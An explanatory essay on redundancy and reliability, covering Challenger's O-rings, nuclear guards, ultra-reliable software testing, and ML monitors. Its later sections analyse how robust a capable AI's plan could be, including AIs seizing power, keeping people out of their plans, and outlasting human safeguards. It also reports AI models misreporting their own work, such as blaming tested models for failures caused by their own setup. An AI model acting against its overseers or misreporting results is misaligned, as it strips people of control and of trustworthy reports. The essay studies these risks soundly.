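The second ring also allowed a leak test that turned out to be harmful. Technicians pumped air between the two rings, and NASA raised the pressure because putty in the joint could hide a leak. But the air blew holes in the putty, and during flight the holes could direct jets of hot gas at the first ring. In the nozzle joints, 12% of flights had ring problems at the original pressure, 56% after the first increase and 88% after the second. These percentages are based on few flights, since the Shuttle had flown only 24 times before the accident. But managers at both organizations knew that the test could cause damage.

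When Challenger launched on January 28, 1986, the temperature at its booster joints was about 31°F. In Thiokol's tests the year before, an O-ring at 50°F had not regained contact with the metal after ten minutes. Cold was therefore a shared cause that could disable both O-rings in a joint. A joint in the right booster failed, destroying Challenger and killing its crew of seven.

Sagan, in a passage Farnam Street reprints, thinks people took bigger risks in the Challenger launch because they trusted a backup. Four senior Thiokol managers had supported a delay, but changed their minds after a Marshall official reminded them of the second O-ring. Others blame pressure to launch, or what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually accept a known problem as normal.

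The 1985 review supports Sagan's argument, because it cited redundancy as a reason to accept damage. But it doesn't show that NASA would have stopped flying if there had been no second O-ring. In 1982 a Thiokol engineer had already written a justification for relying on a single ring, based partly on Titan's good record.

### When someone else is also checking

Inspectors, unlike pumps, can become less careful when they know they have a backup. Suppose one inspector misses a defect 1 time in 10. Two who work equally carefully and independently would both miss it 1 time in 100. If each relied on the other and missed it 1 time in 3, both would miss it 1 time in 9, which is worse than having one careful inspector.

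*Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn's reply to Sagan, suggests further problems with adding guards, such as weakening their belief that they are valued members of a team. Interviews gave some evidence of these problems at US nuclear plants after 2001. But Bunn points out that adding guards could still have a substantial benefit, and that such arguments only show the need to think carefully about the number of guards.

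*Redundancy in Designs* (Yellman, 2006) objects that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasized redundancy's pitfalls. *Redundancy and nuclear security* (Apostolakis, 2004) says that redundancy, as Sagan discusses it, has little relevance to nuclear security. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a growing guard force, and the results supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. A simulation can show that these effects follow from plausible assumptions, but not how often they occur at real plants.

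### Organizations in which redundancy worked

Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts studied organizations that do dangerous work with few serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. According to Downer, Rochlin and his colleagues identified redundancy as a key strategy in these organizations and criticized managers who would remove it for efficiency. Downer also cites Edwin Hutchins's research on Navy navigators, who share knowledge and have workloads light enough to check and help one another. A second person is useful under these conditions, but may have no time to check anything if overworked.

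These organizations also get a lot of practice. A carrier crew lands aircraft constantly, so mistakes soon become visible. A guard at a nuclear plant may never face an attack and could become less careful without anyone noticing. La Porte and Sagan could therefore each be right about a different kind of work. But researchers who choose organizations because of their good records can't tell how many others used the same methods and had accidents.

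Downer focuses on how engineers prove that a system is safe. Multiplying the failure probabilities of independent components can give a figure such as 1 in 100 million, which nobody could confirm in a laboratory. Regulators who demand such figures almost force designers to use redundancy, even where it may add risk.

The calculation also depends on judgment. US and European regulators interpreted an identically worded rule about separating the 747-400's redundant wiring differently, and Boeing had to redesign the wiring to satisfy the Europeans. The calculation can also leave out pilots' mistakes, because regulators assess pilots separately from the aircraft. In 1989, for example, the crew of a British Midland 737 shut down the wrong engine and crashed near Kegworth in England.

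Downer writes that airliners generally turn out to be as safe as regulators predict, mainly because regulators insist that new designs closely resemble earlier ones with long service records. In *The Aviation Paradox* (2016), he contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, whose reliability he thinks we cannot know in the same way.

A clean accident record does little to settle the disagreement between Perrow and La Porte. Missile command centers rely heavily on redundancy and have never started a nuclear war by mistake, which seems to support La Porte. But Sagan found that false signals from safety devices and backup systems in the US missile-warning network had nearly started one. Better evidence would come from counting how often each safeguard stopped a problem, failed to stop one or caused one.

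Airlines record engine shutdowns, which are common enough to measure. For rarer failures, engineers often have to rely on the record of an older design, and adding a safeguard can make that record less relevant. When Thiokol and NASA were defending the Shuttle's joints, Titan's had worked more than a thousand times without a failure, but the Shuttle's joints were longer to make room for a second O-ring.

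## How much reliability can be shown before use

Suppose one flight computer fails on average once in a billion hours, and another once in ten million. If engineers ran both nonstop for ten years, there is a 99% chance that neither would fail, so the test would not show which was better. Engineers may therefore build a very reliable system but be unable to show how reliable it is before people depend on it.

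Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, mainly discuss the second problem. They argue that even if designers achieved an extremely low failure rate, they would not know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. Some designers seem to have come close, but the evidence came from aircraft already in service. Littlewood and colleagues cite a tentative analysis of FAA records that put the failure rates of some avionics software between one failure per million hours and one per 100 million hours.

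### Testing without a failure

If a program fails on each demand with probability *p*, and the tests are independent, its chance of passing *n* tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 99% confidence that *p* is below some limit, testers need so many tests that a program exactly at the limit would have only a 1% chance of passing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.01 gives

n ≈ 4.6 ÷ p

The same rule works for hours of continuous running.

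| Claim | Failure-free testing for 99% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 failure in 1,000 demands | 4,600 demands |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 46,000 demands |
| 1 failure in 100,000 hours | 460,000 hours, or 53 years on one unit |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 4.6 billion hours, or 525,000 years on one unit |

Testing the first three claims is feasible for some products, and Littlewood and colleagues report that engineers completed a test of this kind on Sizewell B's primary protection system. Testing the last claim would take more than 50 years even with 10,000 units running at once, so it isn't feasible.

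A program must be much more reliable than the limit requires to have a good chance of passing. One that fails once in 10,000 demands has a 1% chance of passing 46,000 tests without a failure, and one that fails once in 100,000 has a 63% chance. If a test reveals a fault and programmers correct it, the cautious approach is to treat the corrected program as new and restart the count, because the correction may have introduced a worse fault.

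The confidence figure is also not the probability that the program meets the limit, which depends partly on what engineers had reason to believe before the test. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what an observer with no prior knowledge should conclude. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least *t* more is

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of running for another 1,000, but only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of running for another million. Anyone who expects it to last much longer than the test did needs other evidence.

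Fixing faults during testing doesn't avoid the problem, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first and the rest take longer to find. In one command and control system, the estimated time between failures rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

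### Multiplying instead of testing

Design diversity seems to offer a shortcut. Suppose three separately written programs control an aircraft by majority vote.

1. Each program fails at most once in a million runs.
2. The programs fail independently.
3. The system fails only if at least two programs fail on the same run.

These premises imply that the system fails at most about three times in a trillion runs. If it runs once a second, that is about one failure in 93 million hours. Testers could confirm the first premise with 99% confidence in 53 days per program. Confirming the whole system's failure rate by testing, with the same confidence, would take about 49,000 years, so nearly all of the apparent gain comes from the second premise.

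Butler and Finelli (1991) use this example in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* to show how much the estimated failure rate depends on assuming independence. Without that assumption, they put the system's rate anywhere from zero to about one failure per 100 hours.

They object that nobody can test independence at such low rates. Whenever two programs fail together, the system fails, so no pair can fail together more often than the system does. If the system must fail less than once in a billion hours, each pair must also fail together less often than that. Measuring such a low rate takes as long as testing the system directly.

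Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, a given pair would fail together once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took that result as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate more than 300 times too low.

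The experiments on N-version programming could measure dependence only because the programs failed fairly often. A finding of independence among such programs might not apply to far more reliable ones. For very low failure rates, Butler and Finelli conclude that "negative results are possible, but never positive results". A model that allows for some dependence has the same weakness, because engineers would have to test its predictions at failure rates too low to measure.

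Testers can check a modest reliability claim for a pair of programs without assuming that the programs fail independently, by treating the pair as one system and running 46,000 demands through it. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for physical failures in computers with separate power supplies and good shielding, although nobody can prove it by testing.

### Tests that resemble use

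A test record applies only to the mix of demands tested. Suppose a program mishandles a type of demand that makes up 1 in 1,000 demands at a plant but only 1 in 100,000 tests. It has a 63% chance of passing 46,000 tests. If it passes, the testers would claim at most 1 failure in 10,000 demands, but the program would fail on 1 in 1,000 at the plant.

Testers therefore need to know how people will use the system and how often each situation will arise. Littlewood and Strigini note that some industrial projects have managed this, and that later use confirmed their predictions.

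Computers can now simulate far more tests than they could in the 1990s. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini write that the doubt is now about the simulator and the method of deciding whether each result is correct. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out a dangerous condition, a billion successful simulated tests can't remove that doubt.

Tests can also be too similar. A car that drives 10,000 hours on one quiet road has not had 10,000 independent hours of testing. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work in which small departures from independence between tests made a significant difference. Their later paper, *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), calculates the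 lowest confidence consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs. If the assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a longer failure-free record can eventually reduce this confidence, because easy conditions could also explain the record.

### What a proof covers

A formal proof uses logic to show that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, including inputs that might not come up in centuries of testing. But it can't show that the specification describes the world correctly.

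Engineers could have proved that the number in Ariane 501's alignment software would never overflow at Ariane 4's speeds. The proof would have been correct, but the rocket would still have been lost because it exceeded those speeds. An attempt to prove the same thing for every possible speed would have failed and exposed the fault.

Structural engineers add safety margins to allow for some of the difference between their calculations and reality. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software usually has no comparable measure of stress, and that a small change in the input can produce a completely different output. A program therefore can't be made "twice as strong" in case its specification is slightly wrong.

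Proofs can also contain mistakes. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Without such data, it is hard to judge how much confidence to place in a proof.

### Service records and small changes

Use in service is the most realistic test, but people have to rely on the product while the evidence accumulates. Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown 40 million hours by 2006. If no catastrophic software failure occurred in that time, we can be 99% confident that the failure rate was no worse than one in 8.7 million hours, which is still more than 100 times the target of one in a billion. Even that estimate is generous, because it combines aircraft types with different software. A good record can also end suddenly. Telephone switches in the US reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a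 large outage in January 1990.

A developer's record with earlier products is weaker evidence for a new one. If *n* products out of *n* have met their targets, and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next will too at

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After ten successes, the eleventh product still has a 1 in 12 chance of missing its target. The formula also assumes that the new product is similar to the old ones, and software engineers have no good way to measure similarity.

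Making only small changes to a proven design keeps more of the old evidence relevant. A mechanical engineer can replace the part that fails most often and test the new part separately. But strengthening one part of a structure can shift the load to another part that can't bear it. The effects of changing software are even harder to predict. Airbus found that version L104 of its ELAC software had a weakness to radiation that earlier versions did not have.

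### Simple backups

A separate safety system can reduce the reliability that engineers have to demonstrate for complex software. According to Littlewood and Strigini's 2011 article, Sizewell B's protection had to fail no more than once in 10 million demands. Its computer-based primary system was allowed to fail once in 10,000, so the simpler secondary system had to provide the rest of the required reliability. But multiplying the two systems' failure rates would again assume that they fail independently.

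If the backup is simple enough to check thoroughly, engineers can instead estimate the chance that it contains no design fault at all. Suppose they are 99% sure that it contains none, and the main system fails once in 10,000 demands. The backup either has a fault or doesn't before the demand arrives, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. The chance that the main system fails and the backup is faulty is then 1 in 10,000 × 1 in 100, or one in a million. This avoids assuming that two faulty programs fail independently. But the 99% is a judgment, the calculation leaves out physical failures, and one misunderstanding of the reactor could make both estimates too optimistic.

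### Monitoring a machine-learning system

Engineers can also add a simple monitor to a machine-learning system, which learns its behavior from examples. If the monitor detects a problem, it switches to a backup that engineers can verify more easily. This works best when they can state exactly what the monitor should look for. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) warns that many monitors for detecting unfamiliar inputs also use machine learning, so they are hard to verify too.

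Salako and Muhammad's 2026 paper considers a monitor that checks a self-driving car's planned movements and can either raise a false alarm or miss a danger. In their example, the assessor is initially 90% sure that the monitor makes no more than about one mistake in 9 billion checks. If the monitor makes its first mistake after about 900 billion correct checks, restoring 95% confidence could take another 10 trillion correct checks. An analysis that ignored the type of mistake would require about a thousandth as many.

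At ten checks a second, 10 trillion checks would take one car about 32,000 years, or 10,000 cars driving nonstop just over three years. The result holds only until a major software update or a change in driving conditions, so the manufacturer would have to leave the software largely unchanged throughout. If the assessor thinks a good monitor might never make that type of mistake, no number of correct checks would restore confidence in the worst case.

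EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, is still developing its rules for AI and has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the agency says that it will initially limit how critical AI systems can be and prevent continuous learning in safety-related ones. Both limits make reliability easier to show before use, since a less critical system needs less evidence and test results for a system that keeps learning would go out of date. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA is moving toward requirements for particular areas of aviation. How developers can meet the agency's objectives "remains an open question", according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026).

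### An airliner and a first space mission

Regulators rely largely on evidence of careful development when they certify an airliner's software, so certification does not mean that anyone has measured its failure rate at one in a billion hours. The aviation guidance that Littlewood and Strigini quote in their 1993 paper sets no numerical target for software errors, because the available methods could not give trustworthy results. *Design for Validation* reports that an official at the British Civil Aviation Authority admitted that the agency could not fully verify the A320's software.

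Engineers disagree about whether this is good enough. Some think assigning probabilities to design faults encourages self-delusion, while others cite Littlewood and Strigini's own arguments to defend the existing rules. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone choosing between certification methods must still ask which one makes accidents less likely, and that this is a question about probability.

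A new airliner type also benefits from the close resemblance to earlier ones that Downer describes. If it completes 3,000 hours of test flights without a serious failure, those hours alone give 99% confidence only that the failure rate is no worse than one in 650 hours, which is far too high for passenger service. Most of the confidence comes from experience with the earlier aircraft. Once the new type enters service, 100 aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each add 300,000 hours of evidence in the first year, and the manufacturer can correct problems as they appear.

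A first space mission has much less evidence of reliability. Suppose a new spacecraft has to work for three years and has passed 1,000 hours of testing. The formula for an observer with no prior knowledge gives it about a 4% chance of success. Its builders may have good reasons to expect better, but these have to come from analysis, tests of individual parts and experience with other spacecraft. Some space projects use old, slow computers partly because certifying new ones takes so long.

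Proven parts are useful only if the new mission uses them in similar conditions, which Ariane 501 did not. Its engineers at least knew the planned trajectory and could have simulated it. For a mission to a place nobody has visited, engineers may not know which conditions to simulate.

Littlewood and Strigini's formula for a developer's record gives a first mission a one in two chance of success. That figure reflects the lack of earlier missions to count and is not a forecast that half of all first missions fail. A success would raise the estimate to two in three, but only for a second mission much like the first.

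## How robust an AI's over-engineered plan could be

A very capable AI attempting something new would have as little direct evidence as the builders of a first space mission, but it might have far more resources to devote to reliability. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI whose only goal is to make at least a million paperclips. After making them, it can't be completely sure it counted correctly, so it makes more to reduce the tiny chance that it has fallen short. A bridge builder stops adding steel because the money has other uses, but an AI with a single goal has no other use for its resources, so even a very small gain in certainty can justify using a very large amount of them.

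An AI that applied this reasoning to a plan might give it wide margins, back up every step and prepare several routes to the goal. The argument that such a plan would be nearly certain to succeed has four premises:

1. The AI could afford far more resources than the plan strictly needs.
2. It could turn the surplus into reliability.
3. Its backups would fail independently, or nearly so.
4. It could estimate what the plan would have to withstand.

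All four conditions can be partly met. An AI that only came close to meeting them could still greatly improve its chances, but near-certainty requires much more.

### Twenty steps with a backup for each

Suppose a plan has 20 steps, all of which must succeed, and each works 95% of the time. The plan then works 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. If every step has an equally good backup and failures are independent, a step fails once in 400 attempts and the plan works 95% of the time. If a tenth of each step's failures also disable its backup, the beta-factor formula gives a success rate of 87% for the plan.

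| Backups for each step | Plan succeeds if failures are independent | Plan succeeds if a tenth of failures disable the backups too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 36% |
| One | 95% | 87% |
| Two | 99.8% | 90% |
| Unlimited | Nearly 100% | 90% |

The first backup helps a great deal even when some failures share a cause. An AI might also be able to add backups more easily than a human organization could. A company that wants a second expert on every step of a 20-step plan has to find and pay 20 more experts, while an AI may only need to run more copies of itself.

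The AI could also rehearse individual steps. By the rule for failure-free testing, 4,600 successful rehearsals give 99% confidence that a step fails less than once in 1,000 attempts. If all 20 steps were that reliable, the plan would work 98% of the time without backups. Thousands of rehearsals are feasible for a step such as running a calculation, but not for one that takes weeks or depends on people who would notice the repetition.

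Replanning may be even more efficient than backups. At 95% reliability, one step in 20 fails on average, so most of the 20 backups would go unused. If the AI instead keeps three spare attempts that it can use on any step, and failures are independent, the plan works 97% of the time. That is slightly better than with 20 backups that each cover only one particular step.

Spare attempts help only if the AI notices each failure and the failure leaves the rest of the plan intact. If one failure in ten ruins the whole plan, no number of spare attempts can raise the chance of success above about 90%.

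### When a surplus stops helping

An AI has to acquire surplus resources before it can use them. Suppose this adds five steps to the plan, each 95% reliable and without a backup. The plan with independent backups then works 74% of the time instead of 95%, which is still twice the success rate of the plan without backups. Some things are also hard to get even with ample resources, such as more time before a deadline or a second chance at an event that happens once.

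Backups can also do harm. If each one has a 1% chance of spoiling the whole plan, perhaps by interfering with another part, the plan works 78% of the time with one independent backup per step but only 67% of the time with two. The second set adds more risk than it removes. An AI that kept adding backups to gain certainty would make its plan worse, as the designers of Fermi 1 made their reactor worse by adding zirconium sheets. A careful AI would do this calculation and stop, so Bostrom's point is a reason to keep looking for certainty, which doesn't necessarily mean adding more parts.

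The benefit of the surplus also depends on the kind of failure. Developers can already give AI models extra thinking time, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured how much it helps. The study tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The strictest score was the chance that a model would answer all four variants correctly on each of four tries, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

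More thinking raised this score for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on questions about what a picture shows. Thinking longer helps a model catch calculation errors, but helps much less when the model has misread the picture. Similarly, a safety factor may not help an engineer who has misunderstood which part carries the load.

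### Ten routes and one misunderstanding

Suppose an AI prepares ten routes to its goal, and each works half the time. If they fail independently, at least one works 99.9% of the time. But suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI has misunderstood something every route depends on, in which case they all fail. If each route works 62.5% of the time otherwise, it still works half the time overall.

| Number of routes | At least one works if failures are independent | At least one works with a 20% chance of a shared misunderstanding |
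|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 88% | 76% |
| 5 | 97% | 79% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 80% |

After the first five routes, the AI would gain more by checking its assumptions than by adding more routes. If it cut the chance of a misunderstanding to 10%, five routes would succeed 89% of the time, which is more than a thousand could achieve without that check. A very capable AI could work this out as easily as an engineer can, so it wouldn't necessarily just keep adding routes. It is less clear whether it could find its own misunderstanding.

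Kelly and colleagues' data show how often today's models repeat their mistakes. The table compares the chance that a model gets a question wrong on a single attempt with the chance that it gets the same question wrong on every one of four attempts.

| Model | Wrong on one try | Wrong on all four tries | Expected if tries failed independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 1 in 4 million |
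| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 7.5% | 4.4% | 1 in 32,000 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 16% | 1 in 100 |

Three more tries would roughly halve the weakest model's failures, if there were a way to recognize the right answer. They would barely help the strongest model, because nearly all of its remaining failures are repeatable. But its 2.1% is only about 11 questions, and a few flawed questions or answer keys could account for some of them. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions that at least one earlier model had gotten wrong, so the failure rates are higher than they would be on everyday tasks.

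Using different models doesn't reliably prevent shared failures. On one question about positions in space, 15 of 18 models from three companies failed at least once. Many AI-written programs also contained the same geometry mistake, regardless of the model or language.

Other results are more encouraging for an AI planner. A model that failed one variant of a question was only slightly more likely than usual to fail the other three, so an AI that approached a problem in several different forms might catch mistakes that it would repeat if it just tried again. Kinds of questions that people found hard tended to be easy for the models, and vice versa, so a person and an AI could often catch each other's mistakes. An AI that kept people out of its plan would lose that check.

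### What a plan has instead of loads, tests and repairs

Engineers can build reliable aircraft and bridges partly because they can measure loads, break prototypes, and inspect and repair finished products, but planners have only rough substitutes for these methods.

| What engineers use | What a plan has | Why it is weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Measured loads | Forecasts of events and people's reactions | A new plan has few close precedents |
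| Prototype tests | Simulations and rehearsals of single steps | The steps may interact only in the real attempt |
| Inspection | Monitoring of progress | Some failures look like success |
| Repair | Replanning | Some failures are permanent |

Forecasting matters because an AI must estimate how reliable each step is to calculate how many backups it needs. Suppose the AI thinks each of its 20 steps is 95% reliable, but each is only 90% reliable. With one backup per step and a tenth of failures shared between a step and its backup, the plan works 69% of the time instead of the expected 87%. More backups can protect against this kind of error if failures are independent. With two independent backups per step, the plan would still work 98% of the time.

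Dangers that the forecast leaves out are harder to allow for. Kelly and colleagues found that in about 8% of wrong answers, the model had accepted a false premise or had missed a changed detail in a familiar question, such as a well-known riddle, and answered the original version. A planner with the same habit would prepare well for a situation that only resembled the real one.

Testing has similar limits. NASA launched Mars Observer in 1992 and lost contact with it 11 months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. According to *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay on projects that get only one try, fuel and oxidizer vapors probably leaked slowly past a valve, collected in the feed lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test the parts on Earth but couldn't reproduce 11 months of weightlessness there.

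Inspection is useful only if the inspector interprets the results correctly. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tests of AI models on ordinary work at the research group Epoch AI. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models, though its own setup had caused them. An AI that made this mistake while rehearsing a plan could change a step that worked or trust one that didn't.

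AI models can also overestimate how well they have done. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes a test in which models tried to invent a training method as good as one human researchers had recently published. The models' best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

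*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch's November follow-up, found that none of six models met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. In research tasks, the models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better work by people. This is nearly the opposite of the behavior Bostrom describes. A model that stops after its first attempt doesn't use the redundancy available to it, and one that prefers its own work inspects its own plan poorly. The models may behave this way because of how developers trained them, so the results don't show that they couldn't check their work more thoroughly.

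Replanning can also fail when the mechanism for making corrections breaks. NASA's Viking 1 lander had worked on Mars for six years when engineers sent it new software to protect its aging battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive a correction. A plan that depends on replanning has the same weakness if one failure can cut off the information or control the planner needs to respond.

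Unlike wind acting on a bridge, opponents can look for the weakest part of a plan. France spent the 1930s building the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts, but left a gap at the Ardennes forest. Its commanders expected an invading army to need at least three days to get through, which would give French troops time to arrive. In 1940 the German army prepared carefully for a fast crossing, protected its columns from air attack and went around the forts, so making them twice as strong would not have helped. Similarly, a shared weakness in an AI's plan that would rarely matter by chance could matter a great deal once an opponent found it, and the plan's past success would be a poor guide to its future success. But opponents also have to notice the plan, agree on a response and act in time, and a larger surplus could give them less time.

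### Why later systems may do better

These measurements describe models from late 2026, which are changing quickly. On the strictest score in *Humanity's First Exam*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached 50% and its successor, Fable 5.2, reached 74%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 83% and GPT-6.2 Astra reached 92%. Kelly and colleagues tested the models without tools, but an AI carrying out a real plan could write a program to count objects or use a second camera.

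Models are also getting better at learning from practice. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three recent models were the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. The game's rules stay the same each time, so this is only modest evidence about a plan whose conditions may change. Hong and colleagues dropped one task from their evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities involved in AI research are also becoming harder to measure, so a list of current weaknesses could go out of date before anyone noticed.

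An AI can fail less often without its failures becoming more independent. If tests mostly reveal slips and developers fix those, the remaining failures will be the repeatable ones, and backups will do less to prevent them. GPT-6.2 Astra's results fit this pattern, although one set of questions can't show that it is general. Fixing the slips would still lower the overall risk. A plan with a 1% chance of a shared misunderstanding can succeed up to 99% of the time, whether or not its backups are independent.

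Some kinds of work also let an AI turn many unreliable attempts into one reliable result. Recent models have produced computer-checked proofs of famous mathematical conjectures, though the same generation of models can make simple mistakes such as miscounting mugs. A proof checker rejects every invalid attempt, so failures do no harm if one attempt succeeds. An AI could make a plan more reliable by using steps it can check this way before acting wherever possible. It couldn't do this for a step whose result depends on how people will react, because the only complete check is to try it.

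### Whether engineering practice applies to AI

People who work on AI safety disagree about how much they can learn from other kinds of engineering. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI wrote in 2021 that AI safety's wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices was one of its dumbest mistakes. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, a reply about artificial general intelligence (AI that can handle most intellectual work), says that in one sense the lessons obviously don't apply, but in another they eventually should.

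Much of the disagreement is about specifications. Engineers write down what a product must do and under what conditions, then test whether it does. Such a specification is hard to write for an AI that could found and run a company, because much of its value would come from handling situations nobody had listed. One compromise is to apply engineering standards to the parts people can specify, such as a narrow task or the amount of computing power a system may use.

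An AI planner would have an easier version of this problem because it would know its own goal. But it would still have to list the conditions its plan must survive, and it would struggle to foresee what everyone else might do, much as a human engineer struggles to foresee what an AI might do.

Having only one try makes both problems harder. *Irretrievability* argues that a large project can be one-shot even if many of its parts are not. A shoe company can redesign a shoe many times, but its founders may get only one chance to make the company succeed. Similarly, an AI could retry most of its 20 steps and still have only one chance at the whole plan, if failure would lead people to shut it down.

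The essay is mainly a warning to people, though, since human safeguards against a superintelligent AI may also get only one real test. *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* places that test at the point when an AI first has a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to disempower all humans if it tried. From then on, safety depends on the AI choosing not to try. If the safeguards fail at that point, nobody can correct them and start again.

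Even so, a single try isn't necessarily very risky. Drinking from a new bottle of water is a critical try, since the water could be poisoned, but the danger is so small that it hardly matters. People have also done difficult things on the first try, such as landing on the Moon, by learning enough from less dangerous attempts. The central worry in *On “first critical tries”* is that this won't work for AI, because a system could behave differently once the stakes were real. The essay also suggests avoiding the test where possible, by making sure that no single AI ever gains such an advantage.

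That may require other AIs to keep each one in check, which brings back the problem of shared failures. Several AIs might coordinate, or they might act at about the same time without coordinating, for example if a war made seizing power easier for all of them. Human safeguards also have to work repeatedly, while an AI's plan has to work only once. If 100 successive systems could each defeat humanity and each independently has a 99% chance of being safe, the chance that all of them are safe is only 37%.

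A more hopeful argument is that early AGI will be full of bugs, so the first AI to attempt a dangerous plan will probably be one that overestimated its chances. Suppose 100 AIs each estimate how many years they need to prepare. They actually need ten, and their estimates average ten with a standard deviation of two. The lowest estimate will typically be about five years, so the first attempt will come about five years too early, and its failure would warn people about the others. With only three AIs, the first attempt will typically come less than two years early.

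This argument also depends on the 100 AIs making independent estimates. If they are copies of one model, their estimates may be nearly the same, and the early failure that was supposed to provide the warning might never happen. Critics add that developers fix bugs with each new version, and that an AI aware of its weaknesses could wait or avoid the steps it does badly. In some fields, such as the board game Go, AI went from beating good players to beating everyone within months. Similar progress here would leave little time between an AI able to make a serious attempt and one able to succeed. But Go programs could practice against themselves millions of times. Self-driving cars have taken much longer because they have to deal with rare events on real roads, and a complicated plan involving many people probably has more in common with driving than with Go.
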